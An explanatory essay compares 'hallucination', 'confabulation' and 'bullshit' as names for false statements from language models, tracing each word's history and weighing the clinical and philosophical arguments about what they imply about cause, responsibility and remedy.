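# "Hallucination", "Confabulation" and "Bullshit" as Names for False Output from Language Models

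## The three words and how they came to be used of language models

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Language models often produce statements that are fluent, confident and false. Most engineers and journalists call such a statement a "hallucination", a word that in medicine means seeing or hearing something that is not there. The two main alternatives are "confabulation", a clinical word for a false memory that a patient offers in good faith, and "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for whether it is true.

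In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot for the date of birth of a soil chemist who published four papers in the 1990s and has no encyclopedia entry. The chatbot answers 9 June 1961, without hedging, but the chemist was born on 2 November 1958.

If a chatbot's false output is a hallucination, then a system that is normally guided by the facts has malfunctioned. Nobody chose the malfunction, so it is hard to say who is responsible for it. The remedy is for engineers to find and repair the fault, and in the meantime to base the chatbot's answers on reliable documents.

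If it is a confabulation, the correct date was missing from whatever the model had stored, and the model filled the gap with a plausible one. Doctors do not blame a confabulating patient, but they expect the people around the patient to know about the gaps and check what they hear. By analogy, those who supply the chatbot and those who rely on it have the same duty. The remedy is to provide the missing fact or to get the system to detect the gap and decline to answer.

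If a chatbot's wrong date is bullshit, the system did not malfunction. The same process produces right and wrong dates, and the truth of a date has no influence on it. Responsibility then lies with the chatbot, if it counts as a speaker, or with the company that used such a process to answer factual questions. Correcting individual errors would not solve the problem. The company would have to change what it builds the system to do, or stop using it for factual questions.

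Choosing between the words partly means choosing answers to three questions: what caused the error, who is responsible for it, and what should people do about it? In *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, the philosophers Pantsar and Fabry (2024) treat all three words as metaphors and offer a way to test them. They start from George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's theory, in which a metaphor maps the parts of one thing onto the parts of another and works if understanding the first helps people understand the second. A metaphor can fail because the two things are too different, because nobody can supply a workable mapping, or because the first thing is itself poorly understood. For example, someone who calls a wrong date a hallucination should be able to say what in the chatbot corresponds to the eye or the ear. Pantsar and Fabry conclude that all three words fail the test, but it is useful even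 to people who disagree with that conclusion.

### How a chatbot produces text

The program handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words converted into numbers. Nearly all current chatbots use a design called the transformer, which weighs each token in the conversation against the others and then gives a probability to every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Pantsar and Fabry explain that it can choose at random among the most likely tokens, which imitates the variety of human writing. Because of this step, called sampling, the same question can get different answers.

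The probabilities come from training. In the first phase, pretraining, developers run the model over a vast collection of text and adjust it until it predicts the next token well. In the second phase, post-training, people rate the model's answers or a program checks them, and the developers adjust the model towards answers that score well. Their aims in this phase include correct language, correct facts and avoiding harmful content.

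After the words "Her date of birth is", nearly all the probability goes to tokens that begin a date, because that pattern is common in the training text. For Albert Einstein, the training text repeats one date, 14 March 1879, so often that no other has much chance. For the soil chemist, it may contain no date at all. The probability then spreads over many dates that would be plausible for someone publishing in the 1990s, and sampling picks one. The resulting sentence has the same grammar and confident tone as the sentence about Einstein.

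Many chatbots can also search the web and add the results to the text they predict from. If the search finds the chemist's staff page, the right date becomes by far the most likely continuation, but if it finds a page about someone else with the same name, the chatbot gives the wrong date and cites that page.

Pantsar and Fabry point out that none of this is a bug in the programmer's sense, because a bug makes software run in a way its programmers did not intend, and here the software runs as intended. They prefer the looser term "issue". Given the amount of training data and the limits on post-training, they think ChatGPT cannot avoid all factual mistakes, and they expect mistakes where a fact fits badly with more general patterns. A date of birth fits especially badly, because nothing else about the chemist would allow anyone to work it out.

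### "Hallucination", from a useful effect to an error

The computing sense of "hallucination" is much older than the 2015 blog post to which popular accounts often trace it. In that post, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described a network that made up plausible web addresses and mathematical proofs. Pearson (2024), in *Why “Hallucination”?*, went back to the early technical papers and found that the word had two separate histories, one in text processing and one in image processing.

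The use of "hallucination" for text systems begins in 1982 with a report by John Tait on the automatic summarising of English. Tait described a weakness of FRUMP, an early program that matched incoming text against stored expectations. He wrote of a "hallucination of matches", because FRUMP would "see in the incoming text a text which fits its expectations", whatever the text actually contained. He was most bothered that the program gave no sign of trouble when this happened. He thought it would probably be better for the program to abstain, producing no analysis and reporting that it could not process the text.

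In image processing, "hallucination" named something that researchers wanted. Mjolsness (1986), in *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, was trying to build a network that would clean up fingerprint images, for instance by removing the holes that sweat pores leave in the ridges. He planned first to get a network to turn random input into clean fingerprint-like patterns, and he called this "hallucination". Such a network would have the right vocabulary of outputs, as he put it, and he would then modify it so that a real, noisy print produced a clean pattern close to the original.

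The best-known work of this kind came from Carnegie Mellon University. In *Hallucinating Faces*, Baker and Kanade (2000) enlarged tiny pictures of faces, such as a surveillance camera might capture. For each point in the face, their program searched a library of sharp photographs for the best match at that point and copied its fine detail. It then computed the large picture that agreed best with both the copied detail and the small original. Given several slightly shifted copies of a face only 12 by 16 pixels, the program could produce an image of 96 by 128, with 64 times as many pixels. Baker and Kanade wrote, "The additional pixels are, in effect, hallucinated", and they meant this as a description of a success. In a test on 100 faces, enlarged fourfold in each direction, the program came closer to the true high-resolution image than a standard smoothing method did, and with about 5,000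 training samples it almost never did worse. On 50 miscellaneous pictures, mostly outdoor scenes, it did worse than smoothing because it had been trained on faces. *Limits on Super-Resolution and How to Break Them* (Baker and Kanade, 2002) extended the method to printed text and offered "recogstruction" as an alternative name, which did not catch on.

In their 2000 paper, Baker and Kanade noted that the enlargement adds no new information. They also noted that a person would be much more confident about whether they had seen the face before when looking at the enlarged picture.

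Within computer vision, "hallucination" changed from meaning a useful effect to meaning an error. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, record that researchers on image captioning and object detection began to use the word for objects that a program reported but the picture did not contain, such as a fork beside a plate when the photograph shows only the plate. They credit Baker and Kanade with the first use in computer vision, but the fingerprint thesis used it fourteen years earlier. Work on enlarging images, where the word was once a compliment, now also uses it for errors. *Hallucination Score* (2025), a paper on that task, is about mitigating hallucinations.

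Researchers on machine translation used "hallucination" for output that was completely unrelated to the sentence to be translated. In a 2018 conference paper that Pearson quotes, researchers working with Google warned that even occasional hallucinations could make users lose trust in a translation system, or give them false confidence in a very incorrect translation. Researchers on automatic summarising used the word for claims that the original document did not support. In all these tasks, researchers could check the output against a picture, a sentence or a document.

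Users can ask a chatbot anything without supplying a text, so there may be no source text to compare its answer with. When Meta released its chatbot BlenderBot 2 in 2021, it defined hallucinations as "confident statements that are not true". The press took up this broad sense after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in 2023 the Cambridge Dictionary added an AI meaning to its entry. The linguist Annette Gerstenberg has traced the word from its origins to this latest use. According to the University of Potsdam's *Towards a critical examination of the term hallucination* (2025), she considers this use misleading, potentially stigmatizing and typical of a young field's first attempts at terminology.

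Baker and Kanade's sense of "hallucination" covers every added pixel, including those that match the real face, while the sense that came from text covers only the failures. This difference matters for the later dispute. Under the older image sense, a chatbot's correct date of birth for Einstein would be a hallucination too, because the same process produces correct and incorrect dates. Pearson favours this usage because he thinks it describes the technology better, and he sees little difference between it and "bullshit".

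### Where the technical definitions disagree

Ji and colleagues define hallucination as "generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", which they call the most inclusive and standard definition. They distinguish two kinds, intrinsic and extrinsic. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when an article reports that the first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2019 and the summary gives 2021. An extrinsic hallucination is a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts, as when the summary of an article on Covid-19 vaccines adds that China has already begun clinical trials, which the article doesn't mention. Extrinsic hallucinations may be true, and Ji and colleagues accept that they can even be helpful as background, but most researchers treat them with caution because they can't be checked against the source.

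This rests on a distinction between faithfulness, which is agreement with the source, and factuality, which is agreement with the facts. According to the survey, Maynez and colleagues take "the facts" to mean knowledge of the world, while Dong and colleagues take them to mean the content of the source, which makes factuality the same as faithfulness. Ji and colleagues agree with Maynez and colleagues.

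Suppose a user gives the chatbot a short biography of the soil chemist that omits her date of birth, and asks for a summary. If the summary includes 2 November 1958, the date is correct but is still an extrinsic hallucination. Suppose instead that the biography misprints 1958 as 1985 and the summary repeats the error. The date is false, but the summary is faithful to the biography, so there is no hallucination. In the original case, the user supplied only a question, so there is no source to be faithful to. Ji and colleagues found in 2022 that research on question answering had no standard definition of hallucination. Researchers in that field mostly treated knowledge of the world as the source, which makes "unfaithful" mean little more than "false".

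Later usage is looser still. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik, 2024) collects several inconsistent definitions. One still defines hallucination in terms of perception, as realistic "sensory experiences" that correspond to no real input. Another covers untrue statements that are absent from the training data, so a model that repeats a popular myth from that data would not be hallucinating. A third, from Zhang and colleagues, sorts hallucinations by what they conflict with: the user's request, the model's own earlier output, or the facts. Under that scheme, a chatbot that recommends a hybrid sedan when asked for the most efficient truck has hallucinated, even if everything it says about the sedan is true.

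Berberette and colleagues' opening example extends the word in another way, to an error in calculation. They asked ChatGPT for two times the derivative of 3x², and it answered 12 instead of 12x. The answer contains no invented person, paper or event. A "hallucination rate" that includes such errors measures something different from one that counts only unsupported claims in summaries, and a reader cannot compare the two figures without knowing how each defines the word.

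Critics call "hallucination" inaccurate because a hallucination is a false perception, and a language model has no senses. They also call it too mild because it makes a predictable result of the design sound like an occasional, almost human lapse. The United Nations University argues that this shifts blame away from the companies that build the systems.

### Confabulation in the clinic

In medicine a hallucination is a false perception. A person with schizophrenia, for example, may hear a voice in an empty room. Epilepsy, migraine and some drugs can also cause hallucinations. A confabulation is a false account that fills a gap in a person's memory. The person usually believes it and does not intend to deceive anyone.

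Clinicians distinguish two forms of confabulation. Provoked confabulation is a response to a question. For example, a doctor asks a patient with amnesia what he did at the weekend, and he describes a fishing trip that never took place. Healthy people do something similar on a small scale when pressed for details they have forgotten. Spontaneous confabulation occurs without a question, and the patient may act on it. A retired accountant might get out of his hospital bed and dress for a meeting at a firm he left years ago. This form is rarer, and neurologists associate it with damage towards the front of the brain. The chemist's wrong date of birth was given in reply to a question, so provoked confabulation is the closer comparison.

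"Confabulation" was proposed for language models as a correction to "hallucination". Berberette and colleagues credit the proposal to Smith and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that speaking of hallucination requires believing that the models perceive. The biologists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu took a similar view that year in the Undark article *ChatGPT Isn't 'Hallucinating.' It's Bullshitting*. They wrote that if the word had to come from psychiatry, "confabulation" was more apt, because the trouble lies in gaps in the training data. But they objected to both words because in medicine each refers to the result of something going wrong in a mind or brain, whereas ChatGPT is working as designed when it gives the population of Mars as 2.5 billion.

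### Frankfurt's liar and bullshitter

"Bullshit", the word Bergstrom and Ogbunu preferred, has a precise philosophical sense, which Frankfurt set out in his 1986 essay "On Bullshit". The essay was republished in 2005 as a short book that became unexpectedly popular. In it, Frankfurt distinguishes bullshit from lying by what the speaker hides.

A liar tries to make the listener believe something he himself supposes to be false, and hides that he is doing so. He misrepresents the facts, or his beliefs about them. A bullshitter need not misrepresent either, because what he says may be true and he may even believe it. In the passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes at length, Frankfurt writes: "What he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise." The bullshitter pretends to be trying to report how things are. He hides that he is not trying to report or conceal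 the truth, and that he has no central interest in whether his statements are true.

Imagine a clerk who has to enter the chemist's date of birth on a form. If he knows that it is 2 November 1958 and writes 9 June 1961 to cause trouble with her pension, he has lied. If he writes 9 June 1961 to make the form look complete, without looking the date up or caring whether it is right, that is bullshit, even if the date happens to be correct. If he misreads her file and writes the wrong date, he has only made a mistake, because he was trying to get it right.

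Frankfurt was writing about people, and he defined a bullshitter as someone who lacks concern for the truth and tries to hide that lack of concern. Bergstrom and Ogbunu saw that this was hard to apply to software, which may have no intentions at all. They argued in Undark that someone must have the intent, but that it need not be the machine. On their view, an algorithm bullshits when its creators design it to impress or persuade without taking care that its output is true. In 2024, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater instead split the concept in two, in the journal article whose title the Language Log post borrows. "Soft" bullshit requires only a lack of concern for truth, while "hard" bullshit also requires an intent to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. One reader of Language Log asked whether any of this was new, because people had been calling ChatGPT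 a Frankfurtian bullshit engine since its release.

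## Clinical comparison: is a false answer more like a hallucination or a confabulation?

In *ChatGPT*, an editorial for *Schizophrenia*, the journal he edits, Emsley (2023) describes asking the chatbot for help with a study of antipsychotic drugs and the brain. It suggested that he look at the thalamus, a deep brain structure. This surprised him, so he asked for supporting papers and got five references, with the names of established researchers and reputable journals. One was a real study that did not focus on the thalamus. He could not trace three of the other four, and the identification numbers led to unrelated articles. When he asked the chatbot about studies he already knew, including his own, some answers were plainly wrong.

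Emsley thought "hallucination" was a charitable name for false output from language models. He also thought it was incorrect, because hallucinations are false perceptions. He preferred "fabrications and falsifications", terms the US Office of Research Integrity uses for scientific misconduct. He added that "confabulations" would be a better description if one assumes there was no malice.

Other clinicians who wrote about chatbots in 2023 also rejected "hallucination", but they did not agree on a replacement. Smith, Greaves and Panch argued for "confabulation" in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* (2023). The psychiatrist Søren Østergaard and his colleague Kristoffer Nielbo, at Aarhus University, wanted to avoid psychiatric terms. According to the Center for Humanities Computing's *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin*, they proposed names for faults of reasoning, such as "non sequitur" and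 "hasty generalization", because a more specific label might help people understand how an error arises. Under that scheme, the chatbot's answer that the soil chemist was born on 9 June 1961 is a hasty generalization from other scientists of her period.

In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) keep both clinical terms, using "confabulation" for the errors of chatbots and "hallucination" for the errors of programs that transcribe speech.

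### Comparing the features

A hallucination is a fault of perception, and speech recognition comes close to this because it takes in a signal and can get it wrong. Whisper, OpenAI's transcription program, sometimes writes down words that nobody spoke, especially during silence or when the speaker articulates poorly. De Boer and colleagues compare this to the voices that some patients hear. People who hear voices are also more likely to find words in ambiguous noise, and each decibel of hearing loss multiplies the odds of hallucinating by 1.02, which compounds to about 1.8 for a loss of 30 decibels. Patients' voices often threaten or insult them, and in a 2024 study that De Boer and colleagues cite, 38% of Whisper's hallucinations contained explicit harm, such as violence, sexual innuendo or offensive stereotypes. But patients hear their voices, whereas Whisper calculates the most probable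 text for a signal, and its violent words come from patterns in its training data.

A chatbot that answers a typed question has no such signal to misread. It received the question about the soil chemist correctly but lacked the answer. "Hallucination" fits better when the user has supplied source material that the output should match, for instance when a biography gives the year as 1958 and the chatbot's summary of it gives 1961. The clinical comparison therefore gives some support to confining the word to errors of this kind.

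The case for "confabulation" depends mostly on the similarity that both the patient and the chatbot fill a gap. The patient who describes a fishing trip that never happened draws on what weekends are generally like, and the chatbot draws on patterns in text about people who published in the 1990s. But De Boer and colleagues note that the patient has lost the memory of an event, while the model's "gap" is a limit of its training data or of what its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) encode.

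Many errors involve no gap of either sort. If a model repeats a popular myth from its training data, de Boer and colleagues call it misinformed and do not count the error as a confabulation. Their example of a trick question is harder to classify. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, both people and models may answer two, although the Ark was Noah's. Most people who make this slip know the story. A review of the medical literature, *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, cites a study that linked more than 64% of the hallucinations it identified to limits in reasoning rather than missing knowledge. The review cautions that this figure comes from one study and one evaluation dataset. If it held more widely, "confabulation" in the sense of gap-filling would describe only a minority of the errors.

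Patients and chatbots both usually cover a gap with a fluent, plausible account. In one of several 2023 counts of ChatGPT's references that Emsley collected, two of 35 citations were real, 12 resembled existing papers, and 21 mixed parts of several papers. Smith and colleagues define confabulations as mistaken reconstructions influenced by existing knowledge and expectations, and those 21 citations fit the definition almost literally. These figures describe an early ChatGPT and should not be generalized to current systems.

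Belief is harder to carry over from patients to language models. Smith and colleagues count it as an advantage of "confabulation" that the word does not imply consciousness. That is true of sensory consciousness, but a confabulating patient typically believes his story, and the old clinical phrase "honest lying" makes sense only if the speaker is honest. Teva Brender, a physician in San Francisco, raised a similar objection after Hatem, Simmons and Thornton proposed "confabulation" to him in a letter. Their paper, *A Call to Address AI “Hallucinations”* (2023), reports that he agreed with them about abandoning "hallucination" but objected that "confabulation" would still attribute lifelike properties to the software.

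The absence of intent to deceive applies to chatbots as well as to confabulating patients, but it also applies to a broken thermometer. Doctors mention it because a patient could have lied, and it affects how they treat him. For a chatbot, it is not very informative until someone has shown that the chatbot can lie. Emsley's preferred labels, "fabrication" and "falsification", suggest an intent to deceive. The official definitions he quotes describe what happens to data and results without mentioning motive, but most scientists know the terms as charges against a dishonest colleague.

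Clinicians also look at how a false account escapes the speaker's notice. De Boer and colleagues describe a kind of editor in the healthy mind that checks a retrieved memory against earlier memories, what the person has just said and the task. When this check fails, the patient says whatever comes to mind. A chatbot also lacks a reliable check, and it usually has no record of where its information came from. But the patient has lost a check that the basic design of a language model never included. De Boer and colleagues credit GPT-4 and GPT-5 with some rudimentary self-monitoring, which depends heavily on how the user phrases the request.

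The phrasing of a question affects people as well. Eyewitnesses may "remember" broken glass after someone asks how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other. Similarly, a chatbot is more likely to produce a confident falsehood if the user asks it to explain why vaccines cause autism, because the question contains the false claim.

The comparison with confabulation is weakest when someone challenges the answer. Bortolotti and Cox, quoted by Pantsar and Fabry, say that a person who confabulates may maintain the story in the face of counterarguments. But when Emsley told a chatbot to check a false reference, it immediately apologized and gave a "correct" reference that was also false, and its third attempt was no better. A patient who is contradicted does not usually agree and then offer a different false story. Chatbots do not always give way, however, and Emsley also cites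 a report of ChatGPT convincingly maintaining its errors when challenged. A correction stays in the text of the conversation but does not change the model's parameters, so unless the system stores it, the next user may get the old error. A patient with severe amnesia may also lose a correction, but for different reasons.

### Whether "confabulation" avoids the stigma

Some clinicians object to "hallucination" because they think the term stigmatises patients. AuntMinnie's *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate?* reports an August 2023 letter to *JAMA Internal Medicine* by Joseph Thornton, a psychiatrist at the University of Florida and one of Hatem's co-authors. He wrote that "confabulation" avoids further stigmatising both AI and people who experience hallucinations. Østergaard and Nielbo, whom Pantsar and Fabry quote, called "hallucination" a "highly stigmatizing metaphor".

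The worry that the word "hallucination" stigmatises patients is easier to understand than the worry that it stigmatises AI. News reports use the word for the errors of an unreliable product, so regular readers may come to think that people who hallucinate make things up. That would be unfair, because someone who hears a voice in an empty room and says so is reporting the experience truthfully, and may know that nobody is there. Hallucinations are also common outside psychiatric illness, for example after a bereavement.

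Confabulation is also a symptom. It occurs in dementia, after strokes and brain injuries, and in Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder. If newspapers adopted the word, the families of people with dementia could make the same complaint as Thornton. Smith and colleagues list as a drawback that fewer people understand "confabulation", but its obscurity probably protects patients from the association for now. The word does at least refer to false statements, so the comparison misrepresents patients less than "hallucination" does.

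After Brender's reply, Hatem, Simmons and Thornton soon replaced "confabulation" with "AI misinformation", which isn't the name of a symptom and needs no explanation. Their editorial offers no evidence that the AI usage has changed how anyone regards or treats a patient, so the stigma argument rests on professional judgement. Stigma is still a reasonable ground for choosing between words that are otherwise equally good. It counts against both clinical terms, and more strongly against "hallucination" because it is better known. Emsley doesn't make this argument. He compares ChatGPT to a colleague with pseudologia fantastica, a psychiatric name for compulsive lying.

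### "Confabulation" as a useful ability

Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), a group of literary scholars and a philosopher, used the word in a sense further from its clinical meaning. In *Confabulation*, they argued that false output shares something valuable with human storytelling. People often fill in missing details to make a coherent story, and stories help them understand events and explain them to others. If models do the same, trying to remove every confabulation might also remove a useful ability.

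To test this, Sui and colleagues measured "narrativity", the degree to which a text reads like a story. They trained a classifier on Reddit texts that experts had marked as containing stories or not. The classifier estimates the probability that a new text is a story. They then applied it to three collections of dialogue whose creators had already labelled the replies as hallucinated or not.

| Collection | Who wrote the hallucinated replies | Mean narrativity, hallucinated | Mean narrativity, "truth" |
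|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | People and early models such as GPT-2 | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | 0.638 |

Hallucinated replies had higher average narrativity in all three. In a statistical model fitted to 43,842 replies, higher narrativity also predicted the "hallucination" label, with a coefficient of 0.631. Moving from the lowest possible narrativity to the highest would multiply the odds of the label by about 1.9.

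The result is weaker evidence about chatbots than the averages suggest. The difference is about half a standard deviation in the two collections that include human writing, but only about a tenth in the one ChatGPT wrote. In that collection, the most story-like quarter of the truthful replies started at a higher score (0.768) than the most story-like quarter of the hallucinated ones (0.759). The "truth" group in FaithDial also includes replies that its annotators labelled "generic" or "uncooperative", and bland or evasive replies are unlikely to read like stories, whether or not they are accurate.

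Sui and colleagues then compared narrativity with an automatic score for coherence across 65,287 texts. The association was statistically significant but tiny, with a pseudo R² (a measure of how much narrativity improves the prediction of coherence) of 0.004. They did not claim that storytelling causes coherence, and they had not yet tested whether users benefit from reading confabulated answers. The study dates from the period of GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT, and is now mainly of interest for how it used the word "confabulation".

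Sui and colleagues define confabulation as "a latent narrative impulse to generate more substantive and coherent outputs". This definition doesn't require the output to be false. The impulse leads to fiction only when there are too few details to go on, and it might equally produce a true and well-told answer, much as Baker and Kanade's "hallucination" covered correct pixels too. The clinical word is neutral about the patient's motives, but it still refers to a symptom, and a doctor who writes it in the notes is warning colleagues not to rely on what the patient says. Sui and colleagues' definition drops that warning. This may suit a novelist looking for ideas, but Emsley, who was searching for three papers that did not exist, needed a word that meant something had gone wrong.

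### Pantsar and Fabry's objections

Pantsar and Fabry set out their case against both psychiatric words in their 2024 preprint. (The abstract of the version that appeared in the philosophy journal *Synthese* in 2026, also by Pantsar and Fabry, mentions only "hallucinating" and "bullshitting".)

They begin with the fact that researchers have not settled what either word means, which is enough to fail both words on their test. Accounts of hallucination differ between disciplines, cultures and historical periods. "Confabulation" may refer to memory, to a way of speaking or to a failure of knowledge, and some researchers apply it to young children, hypnotised adults and healthy people explaining their choices in experiments.

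They also object to "hallucination" because only something with conscious perceptual experience can hallucinate, and there is no evidence that chatbots have such experience. They add that a chatbot answers by producing language, which cognitive scientists usually treat as a kind of action, so its answers should not be compared to perceptions.

They argue against "confabulation" on the grounds that a person who confabulates in the memory sense seems to remember an episode from his own past, while a chatbot has no personal past to misremember. They add that people confabulate partly to make sense of themselves and their experiences in conversation with others, and that nothing suggests chatbots do this.

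These points are probably not decisive, because a metaphor plausibly needs only some shared structure that is useful to the person hearing it and doesn't have to reproduce most of its source. Pantsar and Fabry's own conditions allow parts of the target to have no counterpart in the source, and even allow a single item to correspond to several. They do require the two things to be similar in important respects. Pantsar and Fabry's example of a failure is "snakes are just big worms", which leaves out that a snake can kill.

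What matters depends on the listener. Someone about to copy the soil chemist's date of birth onto a form needs to know that the chatbot may have had no date to give, that it supplied a plausible one anyway, and that the sentence looks the same as a correct one. The story of the fishing trip conveys all three points. The person filling in the form doesn't need to know whether the chatbot has a childhood to remember. That would matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to confide in a chatbot as a friend, and "confabulation" could seriously mislead that person.

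Unsettled definitions are less of an obstacle than Pantsar and Fabry suppose. Psychologists still argue about what memory is, yet engineers have talked about computer memory for decades without much confusion. Pantsar and Fabry concede that restricting "confabulation" to memory would remove the ambiguity. They answer the suggestion that the metaphors rely on everyday meanings by saying that ordinary people differ even about words such as "pain" and "lying". People do differ about these words, but a word can have disputed borderline cases and still have clear central ones.

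The weaker requirement also strengthens the case for "hallucination". On one theory that de Boer and colleagues discuss, a person hallucinates when expectations outweigh sensory evidence. A chatbot may do something comparable when it summarises a biography and replaces an unusual detail with a more typical one. The document corresponds to the sensory evidence, and the regularities of the training text to the expectations. De Boer and colleagues note that Whisper does not carry out the calculations in the theory, and the same caution should apply to a chatbot. Still, the likeness suggests a rough way to choose between the two words, with "confabulation" for an invented answer to an open question and "hallucination" for a misreport of material the program was given.

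Pantsar and Fabry also ask what anyone would lose by calling an output "wrong" or "inaccurate" instead. In many contexts, those words are enough. But "wrong" covers a repeated myth, a bad calculation and an invented date, while "confabulated" also suggests how the error came about. That suggestion is useful only if it is correct in the case at hand.

### Remedies and causes

If a chatbot confabulates, an outside memory is the obvious aid. A patient might keep a diary, and a chatbot can search for documents and cite them. De Boer and colleagues include retrieval among their remedies, along with several methods that they compare to reality testing in cognitive behavioural therapy, where patients learn to ask whether an experience makes sense and whether other people perceive it too.

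To check whether an answer makes sense, engineers could have the model work through it again step by step, or they could measure semantic entropy, which is how much the model's repeated answers to one question vary in meaning. If ten attempts at the soil chemist's date of birth produce ten different dates, there is good reason to withhold all of them. For the second question, engineers can have independent models criticise one another's answers before the user sees them. Neither check is foolproof. Emsley asked ChatGPT to check its own reference and got another false one, and models trained on much the same text may agree on the same mistake.

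Confabulation often accompanies damage to the right hemisphere of the brain, and Smith and colleagues compare a language model to a left hemisphere working without the right one's sense of context. In their comparison, a doctor who reviews the model's output supplies the missing context. They also expected that groups of specialised models would soon work together in a similar way.

The methods that de Boer and colleagues list come from the technical literature, so engineers hardly needed psychiatry to think of them. De Boer and colleagues use the clinical comparison to arrange these methods. That may help doctors to understand them, but the comparison has not yet predicted a new one.

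The comparison is also a poor guide to causes. De Boer and colleagues say that human and machine confabulation are alike mainly in observable behaviour, and that their mechanisms are fundamentally different. Smith and colleagues go further than the comparison allows when they suggest that the randomness of a model's output probably accounts for its confabulations. Developers can reduce that randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, which makes the model keep to its most probable tokens. (De Boer and colleagues compare temperature to dopamine, a chemical messenger that antipsychotic drugs block, but say the analogy is only functional.) At the lowest temperature, the chatbot would give the soil chemist the same date of birth nearly every time, but that date would still be a guess if the training text never contained the real one.

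Even in medicine, a symptom does not identify its cause. People with schizophrenia, Parkinson's disease or grief may all hear voices, but the same drug would be a bad treatment for some of them. Similarly, a chatbot can give the same wrong date for different reasons. If the right date was absent from the training text, a search can supply it. But more documents may not help if the model had stored the right date and produced another because of a misleading phrase in the question.

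## Philosophical argument: are language models indifferent to truth?

In April 2023, more than a year before Hicks, Humphries and Slater published "ChatGPT is bullshit", Bergstrom and Ogbunu objected in Undark that "hallucination" and "confabulation" both imply a malfunction, whereas a chatbot that makes up an answer is working as designed. They defined bullshit, following a book Bergstrom had co-written, as language meant to seem persuasive without regard to truth or logical consistency. Unlike Frankfurt's definition, this one does not require the speaker to hide something, so it could cover even Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which by then cited references and warned users that it might be wrong.

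The point about malfunction is correct, but it does not show that language models are indifferent to truth. A weather service's computer model can run as its programmers intended and still forecast sunshine on a day when it rains, and nobody would call the forecast bullshit. An argument for indifference also has to address what the developers built the system to do. Hicks and colleagues, three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, tried to address this.

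### The soft version

"ChatGPT is bullshit" defines bullshit as "any utterance produced where a speaker has indifference towards the truth of the utterance". It calls bullshit hard if the speaker also intends to mislead, and soft otherwise. The paper defends the soft kind with Frankfurt's own examples. Fania Pascal once told the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had just been run over, but she was not trying to deceive him about how well she knew what such a dog feels. Advertisers who associate a cigarette with brave cowboys are not pretending to believe that smokers are brave.

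Their argument that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit can be set out as follows:

1. An utterance is bullshit if its speaker is indifferent to whether it is true, even if the speaker hides nothing.
2. ChatGPT either has intentions or has none.
3. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths.
4. If it has intentions, they follow from its design. Its designers aimed at text that reads as if a person had written it, which is a different aim from accuracy. So it does not intend to convey truths in this case either.
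5. Something that makes claims without intending to convey truths is indifferent to whether they are true.
6. Therefore ChatGPT's claims are bullshit.

This argument is attractive because it does not require settling whether ChatGPT has a mind. But it depends heavily on the step from "does not intend to convey truths" to "is indifferent", which is not justified as it stands. A liar also does not intend to convey truths, but is not indifferent to them. Hicks and colleagues resolve this problem elsewhere in the paper, where they say that ChatGPT cannot care about conveying or hiding the truth, since it cannot care about anything.

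A rock cannot care about anything either, but they agree that calling a rock a bullshitter would be absurd. They argue that ChatGPT differs from a rock or a book because it produces new, meaningful sentences that look like claims, without a person composing them.

### True answers are bullshit too

Hicks and colleagues accept that ChatGPT is bullshitting even when it is right, because the same process produces right and wrong dates. In their view, its errors only make the bullshitting easier to notice. The shared process is also partly why they reject the term "confabulation", which suggests that something exceptional happens when an answer is false.

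As Hicks and colleagues use the word, "bullshit" names an activity, whether the resulting answer is true or false, so it cannot by itself pick out errors. Suppose an engineer reports that a new model hallucinates on 5% of a set of questions and the old one on 10%. If the engineer says "bullshits" instead, both figures become 100%. Anyone who adopts this usage will still need another word for the false answers.

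The word does imply that readers should treat every answer as unchecked, including the ones that look right. That is sound advice for someone about to copy a date onto a form, but it doesn't account for the chatbot being far more reliable about Einstein than about the soil chemist.

### The hard version

Hicks and colleagues put forward the hard version more cautiously:

1. Hard bullshit is bullshit produced with the intention of misleading the audience about the speaker's agenda.
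2. ChatGPT's main function is to imitate human speech, and so to seem like a speaker with beliefs and aims of its own.
3. In many cases it has no such aims, so the imitation misleads people about its agenda.
4. A function that developers have refined through repeated selection can count as an intention.
5. Therefore ChatGPT produces hard bullshit.

The contested claim is that a function can be an intention. Hicks and colleagues note that some philosophers explain the aims of people and animals by the selection that shaped them, and that ChatGPT's training resembles selection. They also appeal to Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means describing a system as wanting and believing things because this helps to predict its behavior. They say that assuming ChatGPT wants to convey the truth leads to bad predictions, and that assuming it wants to pass for a normal conversational partner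 leads to better ones.

If prediction is the test, though, the answer depends on how each system behaves. A chatbot that confidently gives a date of birth for someone it has no information about fits their description well. The description fits less well if the chatbot says that it is a computer program and has found no record of the person.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" also argues that even if the software has no intentions, its output can be called hard bullshit because the person using it intends to deceive. A student who hands in a generated essay, for example, wants his teacher to think that an attentive person wrote it. The paper calls ChatGPT a "bullshit machine" because it contributes more to the deception than a pen or a dictionary would.

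This is fair to the student but unfair to Emsley, who asked ChatGPT for references because he wanted to read them, and who checked them. An argument about the people who use a chatbot can condemn certain uses of it, but does not show that the output is hard bullshit regardless of who asks for it and why. In July 2024, before other philosophers replied, Hicks and colleagues restated their case for general readers in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, where they called talk of hallucination misleading and potentially damaging.

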